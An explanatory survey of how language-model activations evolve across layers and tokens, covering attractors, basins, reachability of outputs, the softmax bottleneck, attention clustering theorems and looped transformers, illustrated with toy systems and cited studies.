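# The geometry of activation space in language models and which answers they can reach

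## Activation space, trajectories, basins and reachability: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that continues text. At each layer of its network, the model computes one vector for each piece of text, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Researchers call this vector an activation, or a hidden state. The activation space of a layer is the space of all vectors an activation there could be.

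As the model writes, its activations move through this space. Many researchers describe this movement using terms from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when a rule is applied to a state repeatedly. In these terms, an activation can enter a basin, a region from which the path leads to one answer and other answers become hard to reach. This could explain why a model that starts on a wrong answer often continues with it, and why a model in conversation with a copy of itself tends to end up in much the same places each time. But "attractor" and "basin" have exact mathematical definitions, whose conditions an ordinary language model only partly meets, and researchers use the words for quite different things.

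### How a transformer writes text

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that read text from left to right and predict what comes next. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, describes this process the way an engineer would describe a control system, using GPT-2-small, an early, small OpenAI model, as the running example.

Suppose GPT-2-small is given the text "The capital of France is". Its tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. For each token, the model looks up a list of 768 numbers in a table it learned in training. It then adds a second list of 768 numbers for the token's position in the text, and the sum is the token's starting activation.

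The activations then pass through twelve layers. A layer begins with attention, the only step at which tokens exchange information. From each activation it computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. GPT-2-small does this twelve times in parallel in every layer. After attention comes a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately: it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result to 768 again. The layer adds both results to what was there before:

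h′ = h + attention(norm(h))

h″ = h′ + feedforward(norm(h′))

Each layer adds its output to a token's vector instead of overwriting it, so researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

The "norm" in these formulas shifts and rescales a layer's input before each computation. Pakniyat shows that this puts every activation on a sphere of one fixed radius (about 27.7 for GPT-2-small, before the model applies some learned scaling). So attention and the feed-forward network respond to an activation's direction and hardly at all to its length. Length still matters when the layer adds their output to the activation, because the same addition changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's. Two activations can therefore be far apart in straight-line distance and yet produce almost the same input to the next layer's attention and feed-forward network, so an experiment's results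 can depend a good deal on which distance it measures.

After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the final token's activation by a fixed matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by giving a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. At temperature 1, a token that scores 5 points higher than another is about 148 times as probable; at temperature 0.5, it is about 22,000 times as probable. The program then picks either the token with the highest score (greedy decoding) or a random token according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-2-small can take in at most 1,024 tokens, so in a longer text the oldest tokens drop out.

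### Across layers and across tokens

Activations can be followed across layers or across tokens. A trajectory across layers follows one token through a forward pass, which is one run through all the layers. In the example, the token "is" has a starting activation and twelve later ones, so its trajectory has thirteen points. A trajectory across tokens consists of the newest token's activation at one fixed layer, recorded each time the model writes another token, and it continues for as long as the text does.

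Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the path across layers "vertical" and the path across tokens "horizontal". They note that each layer has its own weights, so the vertical path through a twelve-layer model applies twelve different rules once each, and the sixth layer may move a vector that the fifth would leave in place. The exception is the looped model, which repeatedly applies the same block of layers to its own activations and is covered in a later section. The horizontal path repeats a single rule, because the weights stay the same at every step. Pakniyat rightly complains that writers on control theory routinely conflate the two paths, since "the activations converge" is a different claim on each.

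### Fixed points, attractors and basins

The strict vocabulary is easiest to learn on a system whose state is a single number x and whose rule is

x → x + 0.5(x − x³).

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Here that requires x = x³, so the fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. States near 0 move away from it, toward −1 or 1. For example, a state that starts at 0.2 climbs to 1. Subtracting 0.3 at the start sends it to −1 instead, but if the same subtraction comes three steps later, the state still ends at 1.

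| Step | No push | Push of −0.3 at the start | Push of −0.3 after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200, then −0.100 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.296 | −0.150 | 0.296 |
| 2 | 0.431 | −0.223 | 0.431 |
| 3 | 0.607 | −0.328 | 0.607, then 0.307 |
| 4 | 0.798 | −0.475 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.943 | −0.659 | 0.624 |
| 6 | 0.995 | −0.845 | 0.814 |
| 7 | 1.000 | −0.966 | 0.952 |

The late push only sets the state back by about two steps. A push changes where the state ends up only if it carries the state across 0. A push of −0.3 is enough to do this from 0.2, but from 0.607 it would have to be just over twice as large.

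The points 1 and −1 are attractors. John Milnor's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) give three conditions for an attracting set: the rule maps the set onto itself, states that start close enough to the set stay close, and every state in some neighbourhood of the set converges to it. The point 0 is a fixed point but not an attractor, because nearby states move away from it. The basin of an attractor is the set of all states that converge to it, and the basin boundary is where a tiny difference in the starting state changes the destination.

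Requiring nearby states to stay close can exclude sets that we might want to call attractors. In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) describes a rule on a circle under which every point ends up at angle 0, although points just past 0 must first travel all the way round. He wanted to call 0 an attractor, so he proposed a definition with no stability condition. Under this definition, a random starting point must have a positive chance of converging to the set, and no smaller closed set may attract essentially the same starting points. Mathematicians had not yet agreed on the most useful definition, so the term was already loose before machine-learning researchers adopted it. Below, "attractor" has its ordinary meaning of a set of states that nearby states move towards when the same rule is applied repeatedly.

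The term "attractor" describes "where typical orbits actually go" and doesn't imply that any agency pulls them there. Milnor explained this in a footnote to *Attraction and Repulsion*, after a group of evolutionary biologists objected that the word implied a force with a purpose. Likewise, if a language model keeps arriving at an answer, calling that answer an attractor doesn't imply that any agency pulls the model toward it.

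Finding what Milnor calls a trapping region is enough to prove that an attractor exists, without following a path forever. A trapping region is a closed and bounded region that the rule maps into its own interior. In the toy example, the rule maps the interval from 0.5 to 1.2 into the interval from 0.69 to 1 in a single step, so the first interval must contain an attractor.

Basins can be more complicated than the table suggests. Every start between 0 and about 1.73 ends at 1, but a start at 1.8 overshoots to −0.216 and ends at −1, even though 1.8 is closer to 1. A start at 2.2 ends at 1 again. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) studied systems in which the boundary between basins is fractal, with detail at every scale, and expected such boundaries to be common. Near a fractal boundary, even a very accurate measurement of the state may not be enough to predict where the system will end.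 A diagram that shows a language model's activation space as two smooth bowls with a ridge between them therefore assumes that the boundary is simple.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, describes how fast neighbouring paths separate: the gap between them grows roughly as exp(λt) over t steps. Small differences grow exponentially if λ is positive and die out if it is negative. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos when the state also stays within bounds. Over one step, a small gap is multiplied by the slope of the rule, here 1.5 − 1.5x². At 0 the slope is 1.5, which gives an exponent of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At 1 the slope is zero, so small differences vanish almost immediately. In systems with many dimensions, a matrix called the Jacobian takes the place of the slope.

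A perturbation, a deliberate small change to the state, can grow for a while inside a basin without changing where the path ends. When the toy starts at 0.20 and at 0.21, the gap between the two paths grows from 0.010 to about 0.024 after three steps, but both still end at 1. Growth across a few layers or a few tokens therefore does not by itself show that the outcome could change.

### Why the toy does not carry over

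In the toy system, x is the whole state, so knowing x is enough to predict everything that follows. A single activation is not the whole state of a transformer, because each layer's attention also draws on the keys and values of all the earlier tokens when the model processes a new one. Programs store these in the key-value cache. Pakniyat proves that the cache and the incoming token together determine the next scores exactly, so the cache is the state. In GPT-2-small it takes up 18,432 numbers per token, or nearly 19 million for a full context, against 768 for one activation. Recurrent networks, an older design, carry a state of fixed size from word to word. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a transformer is a recurrent network whose state grows with every token.

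The effective state may be much smaller than the full one. When Oren and colleagues repeatedly discarded the least-attended entries from the cache, models of about seven billion parameters predicted the text of books almost as well with an eighth of the cache as with all of it. To answer questions about scientific papers, they needed half. Even the smaller state still covers hundreds of tokens.

The growing cache also changes what it means for a perturbation to fade. In the toy, each new x replaces the old one, so no trace of a push remains once the pushed path rejoins the unpushed one. A transformer never revises the activations of earlier tokens, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. If someone perturbs one token's activation, the altered keys and values stay in the cache, where every later token can use them. The newest activation may appear to have returned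 to its old path while the difference persists in the cache. The perturbation experiments in a later section find changes that persist this way, with no visible effect until they alter a word.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with random initial weights, two different prompts give different activations at the last token except with probability zero. The team then made billions of comparisons across six models and found no two prompts with the same last-token activation. So the last activation identifies the entire text before it, and in principle there is a rule from each activation to the next, because one could recover the text from the vector, append the new token, and run the model. But such a rule need not treat neighbouring vectors alike. Two nearby activations might belong to texts that continue quite differently,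 and then the condition that nearby states move towards the attractor may fail. Consistent with this, Jaca and colleagues found that in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, distances between single activations were noisy and tracked differences in meaning poorly, so they turned to windows of sixteen successive activations and to vectors for whole sentences.

Random sampling is the other obstacle. Greedy decoding removes it, and every run with a limited context must then eventually repeat itself. Pakniyat's argument is that the number of possible contexts is finite, so some context must come up twice, and from then on the model repeats what it did before. But GPT-2-small has about 10 to the power 4,814 possible contexts, so the argument doesn't establish whether a loop starts after fifty tokens or after longer than anyone could wait. It also concerns texts rather than vectors, so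 it doesn't establish whether runs with similar activations end in the same loop.

Sampling changes a model's long-run behavior. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) treat a sampled model as a random process that moves from one context to the next. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the process never gets permanently stuck. They prove that it settles into one long-run distribution over contexts, which is the same for every prompt. Taken literally, this means that a sampled language model has no separate basins, because the prompt stops mattering if the model runs long enough.

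But "long enough" may be very long. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model, with only 14 possible contexts, on a string of zeros and ones. The starting point stopped affecting the output within about 30 steps at temperature 2 and within about 300 at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.2 it still mattered after a million. A real model has far more contexts and stops after some thousands of tokens. What researchers call a basin in sampled text is therefore at best metastable, meaning that the process can leave it but seldom does in the time available. How often it leaves depends on the temperature as well as the model.

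### What researchers mean when they say "attractor"

Given all this, most uses of the word for ordinary language models are weaker than the mathematical one. They fall into three groups.

Some researchers use "basin" to mean a region where differences are damped across layers. They nudge an activation at an early layer and check whether the difference has shrunk some layers later. Because no rule repeats and the path ends at the output layer, the claim is only that those layers shrink differences in that region. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) comes close to this usage. It compares the layers to an iterated function system, a family of maps that act one after another, and uses "attractors" for the places where prompts on one concept, such as the Python language or the Lord of the Rings, cluster at particular layers. Clustering is weaker evidence than damping, because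 any layer that represents a topic would place prompts on that topic near each other. It does not show that an activation would return to the cluster after a push.

Others use "basin" to mean commitment, where past some point in the text one answer has become very hard to avoid. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) posits two basins in the residual stream at a given layer, one for the correct continuation and one for the hallucinated one, and a rule that carries the state from one generated token to the next. This formal model has the difficulty described above, because a rule on single activations leaves out the cache. But one can measure commitment without the geometry by cutting a text at some point, letting the model complete it many times, and counting the final answers to get an outcome distribution. If 99 of 100 completions give the same answer, the text is committed to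 that answer. When that answer is wrong, the cause may simply be that it already appears in the text and the model continues consistently with it.

The third use concerns repeated runs. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports on models that converse with copies of themselves. Each model's conversations kept ending in a region specific to that model, across topics, roles and random seeds. The paper calls these regions "attractor-like basins", expressly as an analogy. This use is the closest of the three to the strict sense, because the model's output repeatedly becomes its next input. However, the state is a growing conversation, and each turn involves chance. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) cautions that a cluster that looks stable in an undisturbed run may be an artefact of sampling or of the prompt template. To tell the difference,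 an experimenter has to disturb the run and see whether it returns to the cluster.

### What it means for an answer to be reachable

Basins are interesting mainly because they determine which states a trajectory cannot reach. In the toy example, a trajectory that starts at 0.2 never reaches −1 unless something pushes it. For a language model, whether a state is reachable depends on which ways of influencing the model we allow.

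The most basic question is whether the output layer can express the answer. Its matrix is fixed, and if no vector would give a particular token the highest score, no prompt can make greedy decoding write that token. This limit depends only on the matrix, not on trajectories or basins, and the next section covers it.

A model may hardly ever give an answer that it can express. Under sampling, every text has a probability above zero, so calling an answer "possible" is almost uninformative. For example, a twenty-token answer in which each token has a probability of one half comes up about once in a million attempts. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) therefore defines reachability with a threshold. A sentence is reachable from a given starting text if the model produces it with at least a stated probability within a limited number of steps. Any claim that a model cannot reach an answer by sampling is therefore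 incomplete without the starting text, the temperature and the number of attempts.

The answers a model can reach depend heavily on whether someone changes its prompt or intervenes inside the network. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested changes to the prompt. They took passages from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and used a search algorithm to look for a short prompt that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's top choice. With at most ten prompt tokens, the search succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the 75 most likely tokens. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. We can infer little from these percentages about long answers from current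 systems, because the models date from 2023 and the targets were single tokens. For any model, though, finding such a prompt proves that the target is reachable, while a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists.

People with access to a model's internals can control it more directly than they can through prompts. They can add a chosen vector to the activations (steering) or replace an activation with one from another run (activation patching). In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. A model has a finite number of possible prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite number of activations at a given layer. These activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and a point shifted by some vector will almost never land on another. This result doesn't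 settle whether some prompt could produce the same answer as steering.

The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it leaves open whether a prompt could produce a nearby activation, or produce the same words from a different one. Mishra and colleagues tested this on three open models. They tried to recover prompts from steered activations, and they also tried prompts filled with many examples of the desired behaviour. Neither method came near the steered activations, and the recovered prompts did not produce the steered responses. These results cover only two search methods, so they don't prove that no such prompt exists. But they do mean that when steering brings out an answer the model otherwise withholds, this shows that the later layers can produce the answer from some vector, but doesn't yet show that anyone could get it by typing a prompt.

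## Theory: what the output layer can express and how attention groups states

The output layer computes its scores as z = Wh, where h is the last activation and each row of the matrix W is one token's vector. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with h. In GPT-2-small, h has only 768 numbers, so the model cannot set all 50,257 scores independently. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

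### Tokens that can never score highest

The restriction can make it impossible for greedy decoding to write a token. Take an output layer with two dimensions and four tokens:

| Token | Vector | Score at h = (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | x |
| B | (−½, √3/2) | −x/2 + (√3/2)y |
| C | (−½, −√3/2) | −x/2 − (√3/2)y |
| D | (0.1, 0) | 0.1x |

If x is positive, A outscores D. If x is zero or negative, D's score is at most zero, while the higher of B's and C's scores is |x|/2 + (√3/2)|y|, which is positive except at h = 0, where all four tie. So no activation gives D the single highest score.

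The vectors of A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and D lies inside it. Because D = 0.4A + 0.3B + 0.3C, D's score is always the same weighted average of the other three scores and cannot exceed the largest of them. The same holds in any number of dimensions for any token whose vector is strictly inside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved this in *Stolen Probability* and named the effect after the probability that tokens inside the hull lose to those on it.

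Sampling can still pick D, but with a probability of at most 25.2 per cent. This maximum occurs near h = (0.19, 0), where A has 29.9 per cent and B and C have 22.4 per cent each. Changing the temperature τ cannot raise it, because dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as dividing h by τ.

Some models add a constant, called a bias, to each token's score. A bias can make a token reachable that otherwise could never score highest. For example, if D gets a bias of 0.5, it scores highest in a small triangle around h = 0. But then the length of h matters as well as its direction, and Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) point out in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that the earlier layers may never produce an activation of the right length.

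### How often real models have such tokens

Demeter and colleagues looked for interior words in small recurrent models with 50 to 200 dimensions, trained on Wikipedia text. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate test. It flagged between 2,009 and 6,155 words per model, but they had tuned the test to flag at least 1,000, so these counts don't measure how many words were inside the hull.

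The team recorded the highest probability the model gave each word on the training text, then averaged the 500 highest values in each group. In one 200-dimensional model, the average was 99.0 per cent for unflagged words and 0.113 per cent for flagged ones. A simple model based on counts of three-word sequences gave the flagged words 12.5 per cent, so the text does not explain the low figure. In a stronger type of model, the gap narrowed as the number of dimensions grew.

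Grivas and colleagues then built an exact test. A token t can win only if some h satisfies (wᵢ − wₜ)·h + (bᵢ − bₜ) < 0 for every other token i, where w is a token's vector and b its bias. Each inequality confines h to one side of a plane, and linear programming can determine whether any point satisfies all of them. Running this test on a full vocabulary is slow, so they first tried a shortcut. They started with h equal to the token's own vector, and whenever another token won, they reflected h across the plane where the two tie. They ran the exact test only on tokens that had not won after 2,500 steps.

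None of the seven language models tested, including GPT-2, had a token that could never receive the highest probability. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from one family of 32 models. Nearly all the affected tokens were single characters or artifacts of text processing. The two exceptions were pieces of words, "erecti" and most of the Russian word for "preliminary". Using the same code, *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found no such token in two other transformers.

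A token can get the top probability if its vector is a corner of the convex hull of all the token vectors. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that random points in a high-dimensional space are likely all to be corners of their hull, even when they far outnumber the dimensions. If the token vectors are arranged carefully, two dimensions are enough to give any token the top probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary, as Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation*. For example, when all the token vectors lie on a circle, every one of them is a corner.

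The bottleneck does restrict the order of the whole vocabulary. In the toy example, D can never come first, and because reversing h reverses the ranking, it can never come last either. This leaves 12 of the 24 possible orders. For seven random tokens in three dimensions, Finlayson and colleagues count 352 orders out of 5,040. They also took one ranking from the open model Olmo 3 8B and tested whether the output layer of its instruction-tuned version could reproduce it. This became impossible only once the top 2,481 tokens had to match. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens.

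The output layer rarely makes an answer unreachable in current language models, but a token it can rank first may still be hard for a model to learn to predict. During training, the output layer passes a correction signal back to the earlier layers, and Godey and Artzi found that 95 to 99 per cent of the signal's size disappears on the way. They also trained a transformer with 576 dimensions on a trivial language in which every text repeats one symbol. The model repeated the symbol correctly with a vocabulary of 16,384, but produced mostly wrong symbols with a vocabulary of 131,072. No learning rate they tried fixed this, even though suitable weights exist.

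*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from real text. It compares a 2.8-billion-parameter model's predictions with how often each token follows a given context. An unconstrained set of scores with the same 2,560 dimensions fits those frequencies better than the model does, so most of the model's error must come from something other than the number of dimensions.

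*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) divides the space of last activations into regions according to which token scores highest. To give a particular answer, even a trained model must produce an activation in the right region. If the space is divided by the next n tokens instead, the regions shrink exponentially with n until they are too small for the model to reach. Whether an activation reaches a given region depends on the layers before the output and on the prompt, which a later section discusses.

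### Distance measured by its effect on the prediction

Two activations can be far apart and still give nearly the same prediction. A better measure for many purposes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. Suppose that h gives the probabilities p, and that a perturbation δ changes the scores by u = Wδ. Working through the softmax formula gives the divergence exactly:

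D = log(Σ pᵢ exp(uᵢ)) − Σ pᵢuᵢ

For small δ this is approximately

D ≈ ½ δᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wδ,

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The expression looks forbidding, but it is just half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. If a perturbation raises every score by the same amount, the variance is zero and the prediction stays put. Changes to the scores of very improbable tokens hardly count, so long as they stay small.

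With two tokens, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the tokens' scores, and the weight on a change in the gap is p(1 − p), where p is either token's probability. The table shows the effect of shrinking the gap by 1.

| Odds | Gap in scores | p(1 − p) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.900 | 0.768 |
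| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The same change in the scores moves the prediction by 23 percentage points at even odds but by less than 2 at 99 to 1, a flattening called saturation. A small perturbation has to be about five times as large at 99 to 1 as at even odds to cause the same divergence.

Saturation can make a model's output look stable even when the later layers don't pull nearby activations together, so a stable output isn't evidence of a basin. If a prediction is confident, perturbing an early layer may barely change the output even if the later layers double the perturbation. The output is still stable in the sense that changing the winning token takes a larger push. Testing whether nearby activations converge requires measuring the activations or the raw scores, or comparing predictions that were equally confident before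 the perturbation. The same caution applies to the stable regions found in perturbation experiments, which a later section covers.

Moving in a straight line between two activations can also produce poor intermediate predictions. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with the right mean and spread. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curved path. When they moved an activation in a straight line towards the far end of that path, the prediction reached a mean of 500 with much too wide a spread. Moving it along the curved path kept the spread much closer to the right value.

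They call the predictions for means of 300 and 700 two "attractors", because the model moves from one to the other when the numbers in the prompt switch from one bell curve to the other. This uses the word loosely, since the prompt keeps supplying numbers from the new bell curve, and this evidence alone may keep the prediction there.

### Low-loss tubes around a successful trajectory

The formula for divergence extends to earlier layers. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) consider the final prediction error (the loss) that a state X at a given layer of a trained model would produce after passing through the remaining layers. X contains the activations of every token so far. The states whose loss is below some threshold form that layer's low-loss set. A run that ends in a good prediction passes through the low-loss set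 at every layer, and the paper describes these sets as a tube around the trajectory.

That a successful run stays inside the tube is true by definition. The theorem is about the tube's shape. Let J be the Jacobian from X to the final scores, and let q be the distribution that the loss treats as correct. Near a state on the trajectory, the curvature of the loss is

K + R, with K = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

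K is the matrix from the divergence formula with J in place of W, and the remainder R has size at most a constant times the distance between p and q. If K has a large eigenvalue λ in some direction, a small step in that direction raises the loss quickly, so the tube is thin there, with a width proportional to 1/√λ. In directions where J is zero, a small step doesn't change the scores, so the tube is thick.

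In experiments on real models, Mudarisov and colleagues pushed activations equally far along the most sensitive directions and along the rest. In nearly every layer of every model, pushes along the sensitive directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more. The effective number of sensitive directions grew with depth but stayed far below the number of dimensions.

The tube picture needs care when the target q is a single correct word, because the loss then usually has a slope at the trajectory as well as a curvature. In the experiments, the slope accounted for nearly all of the change in loss under small pushes. The curvature K predicted the effect well only when the target was the model's own unperturbed prediction, which makes both the slope and R vanish. Saturation is also a problem with single-word targets. As the model becomes more confident of the right word, K and the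 bound on R shrink at the same rate, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that K dominates.

The theorem doesn't imply that a state outside the tube moves into it, or that two states inside it move closer together, so the tube isn't a basin in either of those senses. Differences along a thick direction have no first-order effect on one particular prediction, but they may remain in the key-value cache and change a later word.

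### Why tokens cluster under idealised attention

There is one setting in which mathematicians have proved that attention does draw states together. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, strip the transformer down until it applies a single rule for ever. Each token is a point on a sphere of radius 1. There is one attention head and no feed-forward network, every token attends to every other, and the query, key and value of a token are all just the token's own vector. Layers become infinitely thin, so that depth turns into continuous time t. Token i then moves according to

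dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ), where aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ).

The aᵢⱼ are the usual attention weights, and β sets how much larger they are for tokens that point in similar directions. Pᵢ removes the part of the movement that would take the token off the sphere. Each token therefore moves along the sphere towards a weighted average of all the tokens.

In three or more dimensions, for any β and almost any starting arrangement, all the tokens converge to one point. Geshkovski and colleagues proved this for small and large β, and credit the general theorem to Markdahl and colleagues (2017) and Criscitiello and colleagues (2024).

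When all the tokens start in one half of the sphere, they contract to a single point exponentially fast. Attention moves each token towards an average of the tokens. The token furthest from the centre of that half therefore moves inwards, because the others are all at least as close to the centre, so the group never spreads beyond its starting range. Random tokens always start in one half when there are no more tokens than dimensions, which in GPT-2-small would cover texts of up to 768 tokens.

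For other starts the proof uses an energy,

E = (1/2βn²) Σᵢⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ),

which is high when tokens point the same way and highest when all n of them coincide. The movement always raises E, except where it stops. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) lists the remaining steps. A classical inequality due to Łojasiewicz ensures that the tokens settle into some stationary arrangement, and another theorem ensures that almost no starting point leads to an unstable one. Two tokens at opposite poles, for example, would stay there for ever, but the slightest nudge sends them towards each other. It remains to check that every stationary arrangement is unstable apart from full agreement. In three or more dimensions this holds because one can always find a direction in which moving the tokens together brings them closer.

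This is an attractor in the strict sense, since the same rule applies throughout and arrangements near agreement converge to agreement. But all the points at which the tokens could agree form a single attractor, and the starting arrangement determines which point they reach. If every token is nudged slightly in the same direction after they have converged, they stay at the new point. So the theorem doesn't provide the several separate attractors, with boundaries between them, that the basin picture requires.

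### Clusters that last a long time

Before the tokens all converge, they can form separate clusters. When β is large, a token attends almost entirely to itself and its nearest neighbours, so nearby tokens cluster quickly while separate clusters barely attract one another. For example, if ten tokens start at right angles to one another, the cosine of the angle between any two of them at first rises at a rate of 2/(e^β + 9). This rate is 0.17 for β = 1 and 0.00025 for β = 9, which is nearly 700 times slower.

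Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that the tokens can stay near such an arrangement for a time that grows exponentially with β. In their simulations, the energy rises in sudden jumps separated by long flat stretches. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) analyses how the first clusters form, before they merge in pairs. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews these results and shows that the choice of normalisation changes how fast the tokens contract.

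*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) extends both findings to models in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT-2. The tokens still end at one point, but in a simulation with 200 of them, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and hardly moved until at least time 500. A real model has a fixed number of layers, so if the theory applies at all, the temporary clusters are what matter and the final collapse may never happen.

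How many clusters survive also depends on the details of the simplified model. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) studies a model in which tokens cannot attend to themselves and the number of tokens and the number of dimensions grow together without limit. Its fixed points include arrangements with multiple clusters, from a few large ones to a great many tiny ones.

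### How real transformers differ from the idealisation

Simplifications of this kind are common throughout the literature. *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) assumes a single attention head, no feed-forward network, infinite depth, and an encoder (a transformer in which tokens attend in both directions). Relaxing some of these simplifications could reverse the result. For instance, if the value matrix flips the sign of each vector, tokens repel one another and the energy falls. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) found that even with fixed weights, the shape of the final arrangement depends on the value matrix. Feed-forward networks can also push tokens apart, but Geshkovski and colleagues leave them out because current methods cannot handle them. Most importantly, an ordinary transformer has different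 weights in every layer, so the strict notion of an attractor no longer applies.

The theorem also differs from a claim about basins in what it compares. It concerns different tokens within one text, whose activations grow alike as they pass through the layers. A claim about basins concerns different states the model could be in, such as the same activation with and without a perturbation. If all the tokens of a text had the same activation at the last layer, the model would make the same prediction at every position, but that wouldn't show whether a perturbed run returns to its old answer. In a decoder-only model, the next-token probabilities come from a single activation, so the spread of activations across positions doesn't determine them. This counts against Geshkovski and colleagues' suggestion that clustering indicates a small number of possible next tokens.

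The trained model they tested is ALBERT XLarge v2, an encoder that, unusually, uses the same weights in every layer. They fed it one paragraph from Wikipedia and measured the angles between all pairs of tokens. The angles shrank over the model's 24 layers, and more and more pairs pointed in nearly the same direction. When they ran the same layer up to 48 times, the tokens clustered even more tightly.

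## Models that repeat one block: where attractors exist in the strict sense

All of ALBERT's layers have the same weights, so it can run for 48 layers instead of 24. Looped models are designed to repeat a block of layers in this way. These models apply the same rule to the state repeatedly, so "attractor" and "basin" can have their exact meanings.

### How the loop works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers turn the text into a set of vectors e. A block of four layers, R, then updates a state s as many times as the user chooses, and two closing layers, C, turn the last state into next-token probabilities p:

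s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

p = C(sᵣ)

The state holds 5,280 numbers for every token in the text. With r = 32 repetitions, the model's eight layers give it an effective depth of 132 layers. During training, r varied at random, so the model had to predict well wherever the loop stopped.

For a given text, e stays the same, so every repetition applies the same function. The state covers all the tokens, so it includes everything that changes during the loop. When the model adds a token to the text, e changes, and so does the function. An attractor in Huginn is therefore defined only for the prediction of one token.

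A fixed point s* of this loop satisfies R(e, s*) = s*. One repetition turns a small difference δ from s* into approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at s*. The eigenvalues of J are the factors by which it stretches differences along certain directions. If they are all smaller than 1 in size, small differences shrink towards zero and s* is an attractor. A negative eigenvalue makes the state alternate between opposite sides of s*, and a complex pair makes it spiral.

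If some eigenvalues are larger than 1 in size and others smaller, s* is a saddle point, which states approach along some directions and leave along others. If we add a second number y, which halves at every step, to the toy rule from the first section, the rule has a saddle at (0, 0) with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. A state that starts at (0.001, 1) first moves towards (0, 0), because y shrinks much faster than x grows. It takes about 13 steps for x to reach 0.2 and seven more to get to 1. Each tenfold reduction in the starting value of x adds 5.7 steps.

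Repeating a block doesn't guarantee that its state settles. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with a loop whose state, h, is eight numbers. Each step multiplies h by 0.368 and adds tanh(gWh + e), where W is a random matrix and g is a gain. Below g = 0.117 the loop must settle, because every step brings any two states closer together. In practice it settled at gains up to 0.25 and kept changing at gains of 0.30 and above.

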